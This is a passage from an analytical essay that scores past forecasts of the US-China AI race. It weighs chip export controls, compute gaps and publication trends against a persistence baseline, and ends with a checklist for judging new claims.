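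Several of the people who had made the argument about chips helped write the controls. Buchanan and Saif Khan joined the White House in 2021. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the controls to a group who had worked together at CSET, including Buchanan, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the theory "was worked out long before", in 2019 and 2020. Chris McGuire, another official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that the administration had expected the scaling laws to hold and computing power to become much more important.

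This makes the argument hard to score. Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that the United States would still lead in 2025 because it controlled the supply of chips. The prediction came true, but perhaps only because officials who believed the same thing cut off China's supply. Without the export controls, Chinese companies could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they could afford, and the prediction might have been wrong.

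The chip controls of October 2022 can't explain why OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 or ChatGPT less than two months after the rules came out. Most Chinese companies could legally buy the best AI chips until that autumn, yet China had no equivalent of either system when it was released. The American lead before 2023 must have had another cause, such as money or a willingness to bet on large language models.

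The evidence since October 2022 is mixed. On Epoch's index, the Chinese lag fell from 9.6 months at the end of 2023 to 5.9 months in September 2026, the opposite of what the controls' supporters wanted. But China might have caught up completely without the controls. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes two executives who described the shortage of chips as their companies' main problem. One was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us". Both had an interest in getting the rules relaxed, but their complaints fit the behaviour of Chinese companies, which have worked hard to save computing power.

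It is fairest to credit the forecasters for seeing that chips would matter, but to give them little credit for the American lead after 2022. A scorer could also calculate the results with and without the years after 2022, as with any forecast whose condition may not have been met.

### Chips and computing power in 2026

Estimates of how much AI computing power each country has are much less reliable than estimates of how much it can make. Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, said that China could make only 1% to 3% as much AI computing power as the "Western, democratic ecosystem" (MeriTalk, *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*). This figure doesn't measure China's share of the computing power in use, because Chinese companies also run many foreign chips.

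Chan told Congress that Chinese-made chips made up 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. If foreign and Chinese chips were equally powerful, China would have bought about 2.4 times as much computing power as it made, or roughly 2% to 7% of Western production. Foreign chips are usually more powerful, so the true figure is probably higher. Counting smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise it further.

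Planned spending also suggests a large gap. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a total of $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

Chinese output is growing quickly from a low base. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000. Chan reported that Chinese chipmakers hoped to increase advanced production fivefold within one or two years. Without EUV machines, they have to print each fine pattern in several passes with older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

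American chip controls were looser in mid-2026 than they had been originally. The government had decided to let China buy some advanced AI chips, though not the best ones, and witnesses urged Congress to reverse that decision. In June testimony to the Senate banking committee, Feith (2026) said the administration's policy was still to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China. He thought computing power would probably decide the contest, and complained that enforcement had weakened.

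### Why a large gap produced a short lag

If American companies have many times more computing power, one might expect Chinese models to be years behind. The main reason they aren't is that the computing power needed for any given level of capability keeps falling. Egan cites research showing that better methods halve it about every eight months. If a leader has *k* times as much computing power as a follower, the follower can match the leader's present model after

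8 × log₂(*k*) months

provided that it learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does. The wait is shorter if the follower is also buying more chips. The last column below assumes that its computing power doubles every eight months, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

| Leader's advantage | Lag from better methods alone | Lag if the follower's computing power also doubles every eight months |
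|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4.5 times | 17 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 13 months |
| 30 times | 39 months | 20 months |

Even a thirtyfold advantage therefore gives a lag of less than two years if the follower keeps growing. The relevant advantage, *k*, is also smaller than the ratio of the national totals, because the best model comes from one company's training run. Several companies share the American total and use much of it to serve customers. Microsoft invested about $80 billion in AI in 2025, or 4.5 times Alibaba's yearly average. An advantage of that size would give a lag of nine months, close to the 8.5 months measured at the end of 2025. The match is partly luck, because neither company made its country's best model at that date.

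Chinese companies also tried to reduce the computing power their models needed. Many of these models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model is active for each piece of text. Some store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, so the parameters take up a quarter of the memory. American companies use the same techniques, so these alone can't explain how China kept up. Liang has even said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power as their rivals to get the same results.

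Catching up also takes fewer resources than leading. Egan writes that DeepSeek's R1 probably drew on OpenAI's knowledge. DeepSeek may have trained it on answers from OpenAI's o1, or its staff may have picked up ideas from "informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties". Chan accepts that Chinese companies trained on American models' answers, but he argues that this can improve a model only so much and that the companies also made real innovations. He also lists smuggled chips and rented foreign computers among the causes. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

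Forecasters who stressed chips were right that chips were scarce and that governments would fight over them, but they underestimated how fast a follower could catch up with fewer. Egan, for example, wrote in July 2025 that the gap in capability between the two countries "should widen" if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hurt China. On Epoch's index, the gap instead shrank between the end of 2025 and September 2026. She gave no deadline, though, and the gap could still widen as American companies install new chips.

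The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from each other. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and by 2025 all foreign suppliers had 59%. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. A forecast based on China's dependence in 2020 should therefore become less reliable each year.

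Chips are also a poor guide to which country will make the most use of AI. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that computing power mainly helps a country to build the best models, and that spreading them around the world and using them for national security are separate contests. He feared that the United States would repeat the experience of Britain and France, which invented the tank in the First World War but used it less well than Germany at the start of the Second.

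## Comparing the kinds of reasoning

Of the 36 claims in the earlier verdict tables, 13 are settled, 13 are too vague to score, nine are not yet due, and one is excluded because its condition was only partly met. The table below lists the settled claims. It omits the crowd forecasts because members of a crowd give probabilities but no shared reason.

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Kind of reasoning | Deadline | Verdict | Compared with persistence |
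|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017 | China has caught up (probably a restated goal) | Government plans | End of 2020 | Wrong | Worse |
| Schmidt, 2017 | China is better than the United States (probably a restated goal) | Government plans | End of 2025 | Wrong | Worse |
| Schmidt, 2017 | The American lead continues | Government plans | November 2022 | Right | Same |
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020 | The United States keeps a narrow lead | Government plans | August 2025 | Right | Same |
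| Fiorina, 2015 | The Chinese can't innovate | Innovation culture | None | Wrong | No baseline |
| Wang, probably 2019 | The next breakthrough is more likely in America | Innovation culture | Next breakthrough | Right | Same |
| Lee, 2018 | China takes the lead in AI | Data | September 2023 | Wrong | Worse |
| Lee, 2018 | The United States leads in business AI | Data | September 2023 | Partly right | Same |
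| Lee, 2018 | China leads in perception AI | Data | September 2023 | Right | Same |
| Lee, 2018 | China and the United States leave all others far behind | Data | None | Partly right | No baseline |
| Cady and Etzioni, 2019 | China leads in the top 50% of papers | Publication trends | 2019 | Right | Better |
| Cady and Etzioni, 2019 | China leads in the top 10% of papers | Publication trends | 2020 | Right | Better |
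| Hwang, 2018 | Rivalry over AI becomes largely a rivalry over chips | Computing power | None | Right | No baseline |

The hit rate is 54%, or 62% with half credit for the two partly correct claims. The persistence baseline gives a comparison forecast for ten of the claims. On those ten, the forecasters were right six times and the baseline seven times.

Only forecasts based on publication trends beat persistence, and both successes were about papers. The other kinds of reasoning have too few settled claims to rank. Talent has no settled claims, and computing power has one, which doesn't name a leader. The two correct claims under government plans had little to do with Beijing's plan, since confidence in its targets would be a reason to doubt that the American lead would last.

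### Who leads, and how fast the gap closes

A forecaster can name the right leader and still badly misjudge how far ahead it is, so the next table separates the two questions. It also includes arguments that never produced a scorable claim.

| Kind of reasoning | Which country would have the best model | How far China would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Government plans | Wrong where forecasters gave China the lead by 2025 | Right direction, but dates too early |
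| Innovation culture | Right so far | Underestimated China |
| Data | Wrong | Right direction, but user data explain little of it |
| Publication trends | Wrong if applied to models | Right direction, with no date for models |
| Talent | Right by employer until 2025, wrong by first degree | Right that China would become the main challenger |
| Computing power | Right, partly because officials acted on it | Underestimated China |

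No kind of reasoning did well on both questions. The arguments favouring the United States led people to expect a bigger lead than it had by 2026, while most of those favouring China led people to expect it to take the lead too soon.

Scoring forecasts by their error in months can reverse the ranking given by whether they named the right leader. Suppose one person predicted that the two countries would be level at the end of 2025, and another that China would be two years behind. China was actually 8.5 months behind. The second person named the right leader but was off by 15.5 months, almost twice the first person's error of 8.5 months. A scorer should therefore record both the leader and the lag.

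### How many independent trials there were

Six of the 13 verdicts depend on the same fact, that American companies had the best models from 2020 to 2025. Schmidt and Lee together made eight of the claims. Treating the claims as 13 independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

Suppose 20 people each had a 50% chance of naming the right leader. If their results were independent, the standard error of their hit rate (its typical distance from the true 50%) would be √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points.

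Now suppose that all 20 picked the same country and that they divided themselves about equally among three deadlines: the end of 2020, 2023 and 2025. Everyone with the same deadline is right or wrong together, so there are at most three trials. The deadlines are also related, because a country that leads in 2023 will probably still lead in 2025. If the lead has a chance *q* of changing hands each year, the correlation between the results *t* years apart is:

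(1 − 2*q*)^*t*

At *q* = 10%, the correlations are 0.64 for deadlines two years apart, 0.51 for three years and 0.33 for five. They add up to 1.48, so the equivalent number of independent trials is 9 / (3 + 2 × 1.48), or about 1.5.

| Chance that the lead changes in a year | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error of the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (deadlines unrelated) | 3.0 | 29 points |
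| 25% | 2.4 | 33 points |
| 10% | 1.5 | 41 points |
| 5% | 1.2 | 45 points |
| Twenty fully independent forecasts | 20 | 11 points |

At 10%, the uncertainty is almost four times what a simple count of forecasts would suggest. Collecting another 200 forecasts for the same three dates wouldn't reduce it.

Comparing kinds of reasoning is harder still when each kind favours a different country. If everyone who stressed chips picked the United States and everyone who stressed data picked China, one run of American success would give the first group a hit rate of 100% and the second 0%. Those rates would be weak evidence, because they would come from only one or two trials. More evidence has to come from forecasts on other subjects, such as papers, robots or driverless cars, or from other predictions that the same reasoning implies.

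### Changing the definition of "caught up"

The threshold for "caught up" affects relatively few verdicts, because most of the claims are about who is ahead. The next table applies three thresholds to the claims about overall capability that have a date. China counts as level with the US if its lag is no longer than the threshold, and in that case neither country counts as leading.

| Claim | Chinese lag at the deadline | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
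|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has caught up by the end of 2020 | Unknown | Wrong | Wrong | Can't tell |
| The American lead continues to November 2022 | Unknown | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| China leads by September 2023 | No exact figure | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The United States keeps a narrow lead to August 2025 | About 4.5 months | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| China leads by the end of 2025 | 8.5 months | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

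The claim for 2020 fails at six months because OpenAI had published GPT-3 by the end of June that year, and China still had nothing close to it in December. At 12 months, the comparison is with the American models of late 2019, for which there are no common scores.

Only the verdict on Allison and Schmidt's forecast clearly changes with the date chosen. On Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, the best Chinese model in August 2025 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 145.3 points. The first American model to score that high was OpenAI's o3, in mid-April. The six-month threshold would therefore make the countries level in August but not in December, when China's lag had grown to 8.5 months.

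Marking Allison and Schmidt wrong would be harsh, since they predicted a *narrow* lead and 4.5 months is narrow. It is better to use the threshold only for claims that China has caught up, and to judge claims about leading by which country has the best model. A twelve-month threshold is too loose in any case, because under it China would have been level at the end of 2023, at the end of 2025 and in September 2026.

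The choice of index can matter as much as the threshold. In July 2026 scaling01 fitted trend lines to two indexes and found that China was 2.9 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months behind on Epoch's. China would therefore count as level on the Artificial Analysis index with a three-month threshold, but would narrowly miss a six-month threshold on Epoch's. If the trends continued, Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

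### Leaving out restated goals and conditional forecasts

The hit rate also depends on which claims the scorer includes. The conditional forecasts here are Allison and Schmidt's, which assumed the current trajectory would continue, and both of those by Cady and Etzioni, which assumed current trends would continue.

| Claims kept | Number | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
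| All settled claims | 13 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 54% |
| Without restated goals | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 64% |
| Without conditional forecasts | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| Without either | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The second row is the fairest. Schmidt was probably restating Beijing's goals, and ignoring Cady and Etzioni's condition keeps their forecast open to failure.

Leaving out the restated goals also makes the forecasters do better than persistence (assuming no change) instead of worse. On the eight claims that remain comparable, the forecasters were right six times and persistence was right five times. The result therefore depends on how one reads a few sentences in one speech. Leaving out the conditional forecasts lowers the forecasters' score relative to persistence, because it removes the only two claims that beat it.

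### Assigning reasons after the outcome is known

The "kind of reasoning" column is based on a single reading of the sources, done after the outcomes were known, so hindsight could easily have affected it. A reader who knows that chips became important may notice a passing remark about chips in a successful forecast and overlook the same remark in a failed one.

Asking the forecasters for their reasons now wouldn't solve the problem. Tetlock notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

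A better method is to have two people code the original passages separately, without seeing the verdicts. An assistant can remove the speakers' names and replace the countries with "A" and "B". Some passages will still be recognisable from details such as a population of over a billion, which only two countries have, but the coders will at least have to work from the text.

The scorer then checks how often the coders agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

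*κ* = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *P* is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and *E* is the share expected by chance. Suppose they code 40 passages, with these invented results:

| Kind of reasoning | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government plans | 12 | 10 |
| Innovation culture | 6 | 6 |
| Data | 8 | 10 |
| Publication trends | 4 | 4 |
| Talent | 4 | 4 |
| Computing power | 6 | 6 |

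For each row, multiplying the two coders' shares gives the chance that both would pick that reason at random. For government plans, this is 12/40 × 10/40, or 7.5%. Adding all six rows gives *E* = 19%. If the coders agree on 30 of the 40 passages, *P* is 75% and kappa is 0.56/0.81, or 0.69. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement. A third person can settle the ten disputed passages, and the scorer can calculate the results with and without them.

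Good agreement doesn't help when a forecaster really had several reasons. Lee relied on data and fierce competition, and Schmidt cited both supercomputers and papers in 2020. The scorer could divide the verdict equally among the reasons, but that would credit arguments that had nothing to do with the result.

Testing what each reason implies by itself is more informative. For example, one can check whether the makers of the best Chinese models had the most user data or were among the plan's champions. Such tests can assess two reasons separately even when one person used both for the same forecast.

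### Warnings that may have worked

A warning can prevent the event it describes. If a doctor warns a patient about a heart attack, and the patient stops smoking and never has one, the warning was not necessarily mistaken. Several AI forecasters wanted their warnings to work this way, and some who stressed the importance of chips later helped write the export controls.

One remedy is to calculate the hit rate with the unsettled warnings counted first as all wrong, then as all right. Five warnings discussed earlier are unsettled (Allen's, Zwetsloot's, MacroPolo's, Schmidt's from July 2020 and the NSCAI's). Adding them to the 13 settled claims gives a hit rate of 39% if all are wrong and 67% if all are right. The true rate is probably in between, but the range is too wide to support a firm judgment of people who issue warnings.

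A policy can't have prevented anything before it began, so the US export controls of October 2022 don't excuse a forecast that China would catch up by 2020. Forecasters could give two probabilities, one with the policy they want and one without it. If the government adopts the policy, the first can be scored.

Another remedy is to change one outcome and see which results still hold. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) rescored old forecasts about nuclear weapons as if Iran had become a nuclear power before 2022. This increased the specialists' advantage over other forecasters. Rescoring the forecasts as if there had been a nuclear war before 2022 eliminated that advantage.

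The same exercise works for AI. If China had taken the lead in mid-2025 and kept it to the end of the year, the restated goal for 2025 would have been right and Allison and Schmidt's forecast wrong. The overall hit rate would still be 54%, but persistence would no longer be right about every deadline for the best model. A hit rate can therefore stay the same while the evidence about who forecast well changes a great deal.

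### Dull forecasts that nobody remembers

People who correctly said that little would change are probably missing from the table. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, explained why in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). A television producer will choose an expert who confidently predicts a coup over one who expects the status quo to continue.

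Finding missing forecasts that predicted no change would make the forecasters of the period look more accurate but not more skilful. Suppose a search found ten forgotten forecasts that the United States would keep the best models until 2025. The hit rate would rise from 54% to 74%, but the share of comparable claims that beat persistence would fall from 20% to 10%, because all ten would only match it.

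Fame may also be a sign of poor judgment. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book reports that forecasters who were more prominent in the media were more overconfident. According to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, which quotes a review in The New Yorker, better-known forecasters were also less reliable. A collection of famous AI forecasts may therefore understate how well less prominent people did.

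### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock's study ran for almost 20 years and is still the best-known test of expert forecasting. According to Collins, experts saw three possible outcomes for each question, such as economic growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then measured calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether experts gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't).

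*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports some 280 experts and 28,000 predictions. A review of the later book *Superforecasting* gives 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. The second prediction count is nearly three times the first, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves ("foxes") beat those who applied one big idea everywhere ("hedgehogs"). About 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" didn't. On that record, Chaillan's "already a done deal" should be read as a probability of about 73%.

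People sometimes overstate the study's findings by using it to argue that experts know nothing. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and that the answer options helped random guessers by excluding absurd predictions, such as growth of a million per cent. Collins accepts this but thinks experts should still be compared with simple extrapolation, and they did poorly by that standard.

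The nuclear forecasts show that specialists can beat a forecast of no change. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts could be scored in 2022. Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others, and they easily beat the no-change forecast at 10 and 25 years. But specialists in border disputes were no better than anyone else at predicting border changes (0.097 against 0.092). Both groups of specialists were small, with only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years.

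The AI forecasts mostly agree with this work. A forecast of no change was hard to beat. Lee expected too much change too soon, as did Schmidt if the dates were his own forecast, but Fiorina made the opposite mistake and underestimated China. Ding and the Center for Data Innovation combined many measures instead of relying on one idea. They got the leader right, but predicting no change would have done so too.

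The AI record can't show whether specialists have the skill that Tetlock's nuclear specialists had. The nuclear study covered 42 combinations of country and starting year, and nuclear status changed in five of them within 25 years, so forecasters could show that they knew *which* cases would change. The contest for the best AI model has involved only one pair of countries and no change of leader.

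### Fitting trends and asking experts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares methods more directly. Of the nine features of past forecasts it tested, only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but came true about as often.

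These findings call for some caution. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the subject for a charitable funder, didn't find the study's random baselines convincing. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) also points out that very few studies can show why one method did better. For example, people may use trend-fitting mainly for things that change steadily, which would be easier to predict by any method.

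Older forecasts fit that explanation. Albright (2002) reported that in a set of forecasts made in 1967, about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in all other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady trends in capability and cost that computing already had.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison by testing expert judgment and models on the same six energy technologies. They produced forecasts from past years' data and checked them against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' central estimates were closer to it. Yet both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and markets had changed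 the whole industry. Forecasters who relied on chips to predict China's progress in AI made a similar mistake.

Experts may do better when they judge only what they know well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate the complexity of a technology's parts and a statistical model turns the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. For AI, engineers could estimate how many chips a factory will make, and a model could convert that into a lag between countries.

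Trends also have limits that one can calculate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats progress as a random walk, in which each year's change is a steady trend plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* past changes, the variance of the error *t* years ahead is proportional to:

*t* + *t*²/*m*

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated trend. Cady and Etzioni used about five years of data. With *m* = 5, the expression is 1.2 for their forecast one year ahead (2019) and 16.8 for the one seven years ahead (2025). The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it would be almost four times as large for 2025 as for 2019.

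The AI record supports using trends to forecast papers one or two years ahead, but not the idea that trends are especially good at predicting when something will happen. CSET dated China's lead in the top 1% of papers seven years earlier than Cady and Etzioni had expected, and in the longer test on Hung's data, the trend did slightly worse than persistence. There is also little sign that experts were good at predicting whether China would take the lead, since most of the claims that it will are not yet due.

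Surveys of AI researchers give another reason not to trust a short run of success. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later, which suggested excellent judgment. When a new group answered the same questions in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none later. Alexander suspected that both groups had named whatever delay sounded reasonable, and that this happened to work the first time. Persistence has a perfect record so far on the best AI model, but it could fail in the same way, because it will always miss the year in which the lead changes.

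### A checklist for a new claim

1. **Identify the country, measure, threshold and deadline.** The full headline of Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) ends "China closes the technology gap with the U.S.", which could mean that the gap is shrinking or that it has gone.
2. **Find out whose forecast it is.** A speaker may be restating a government's goal, and several experts may be relying on the same source.
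3. **Try a second measure.** Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) relied on the 2.7% gap in Arena ratings, at a time when Epoch's index still showed a lag of months.
4. **Ask how long the lead must last.** State of AI Report wrote that a Chinese lab would need to hold first place "long enough to change market perception". A scorer would need a number of days.
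5. **Compare the claim with no change and with the recent trend.** Ahmed's warning that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind sounds dramatic, but the lag was already about that long at the end of 2023 and 2025.
6. **Ask for a probability.** Treat "could" and "may" as unscorable, and treat certainty as something well short of 100%.
7. **Test the reason separately.** Gul argues that China's strength lies in its many labs. If so, the best Chinese model should keep coming from different companies, whichever country leads.
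8. **Write down now what would excuse a failure.** If a new law or export control would cancel the forecast, the forecaster should say so before the deadline.
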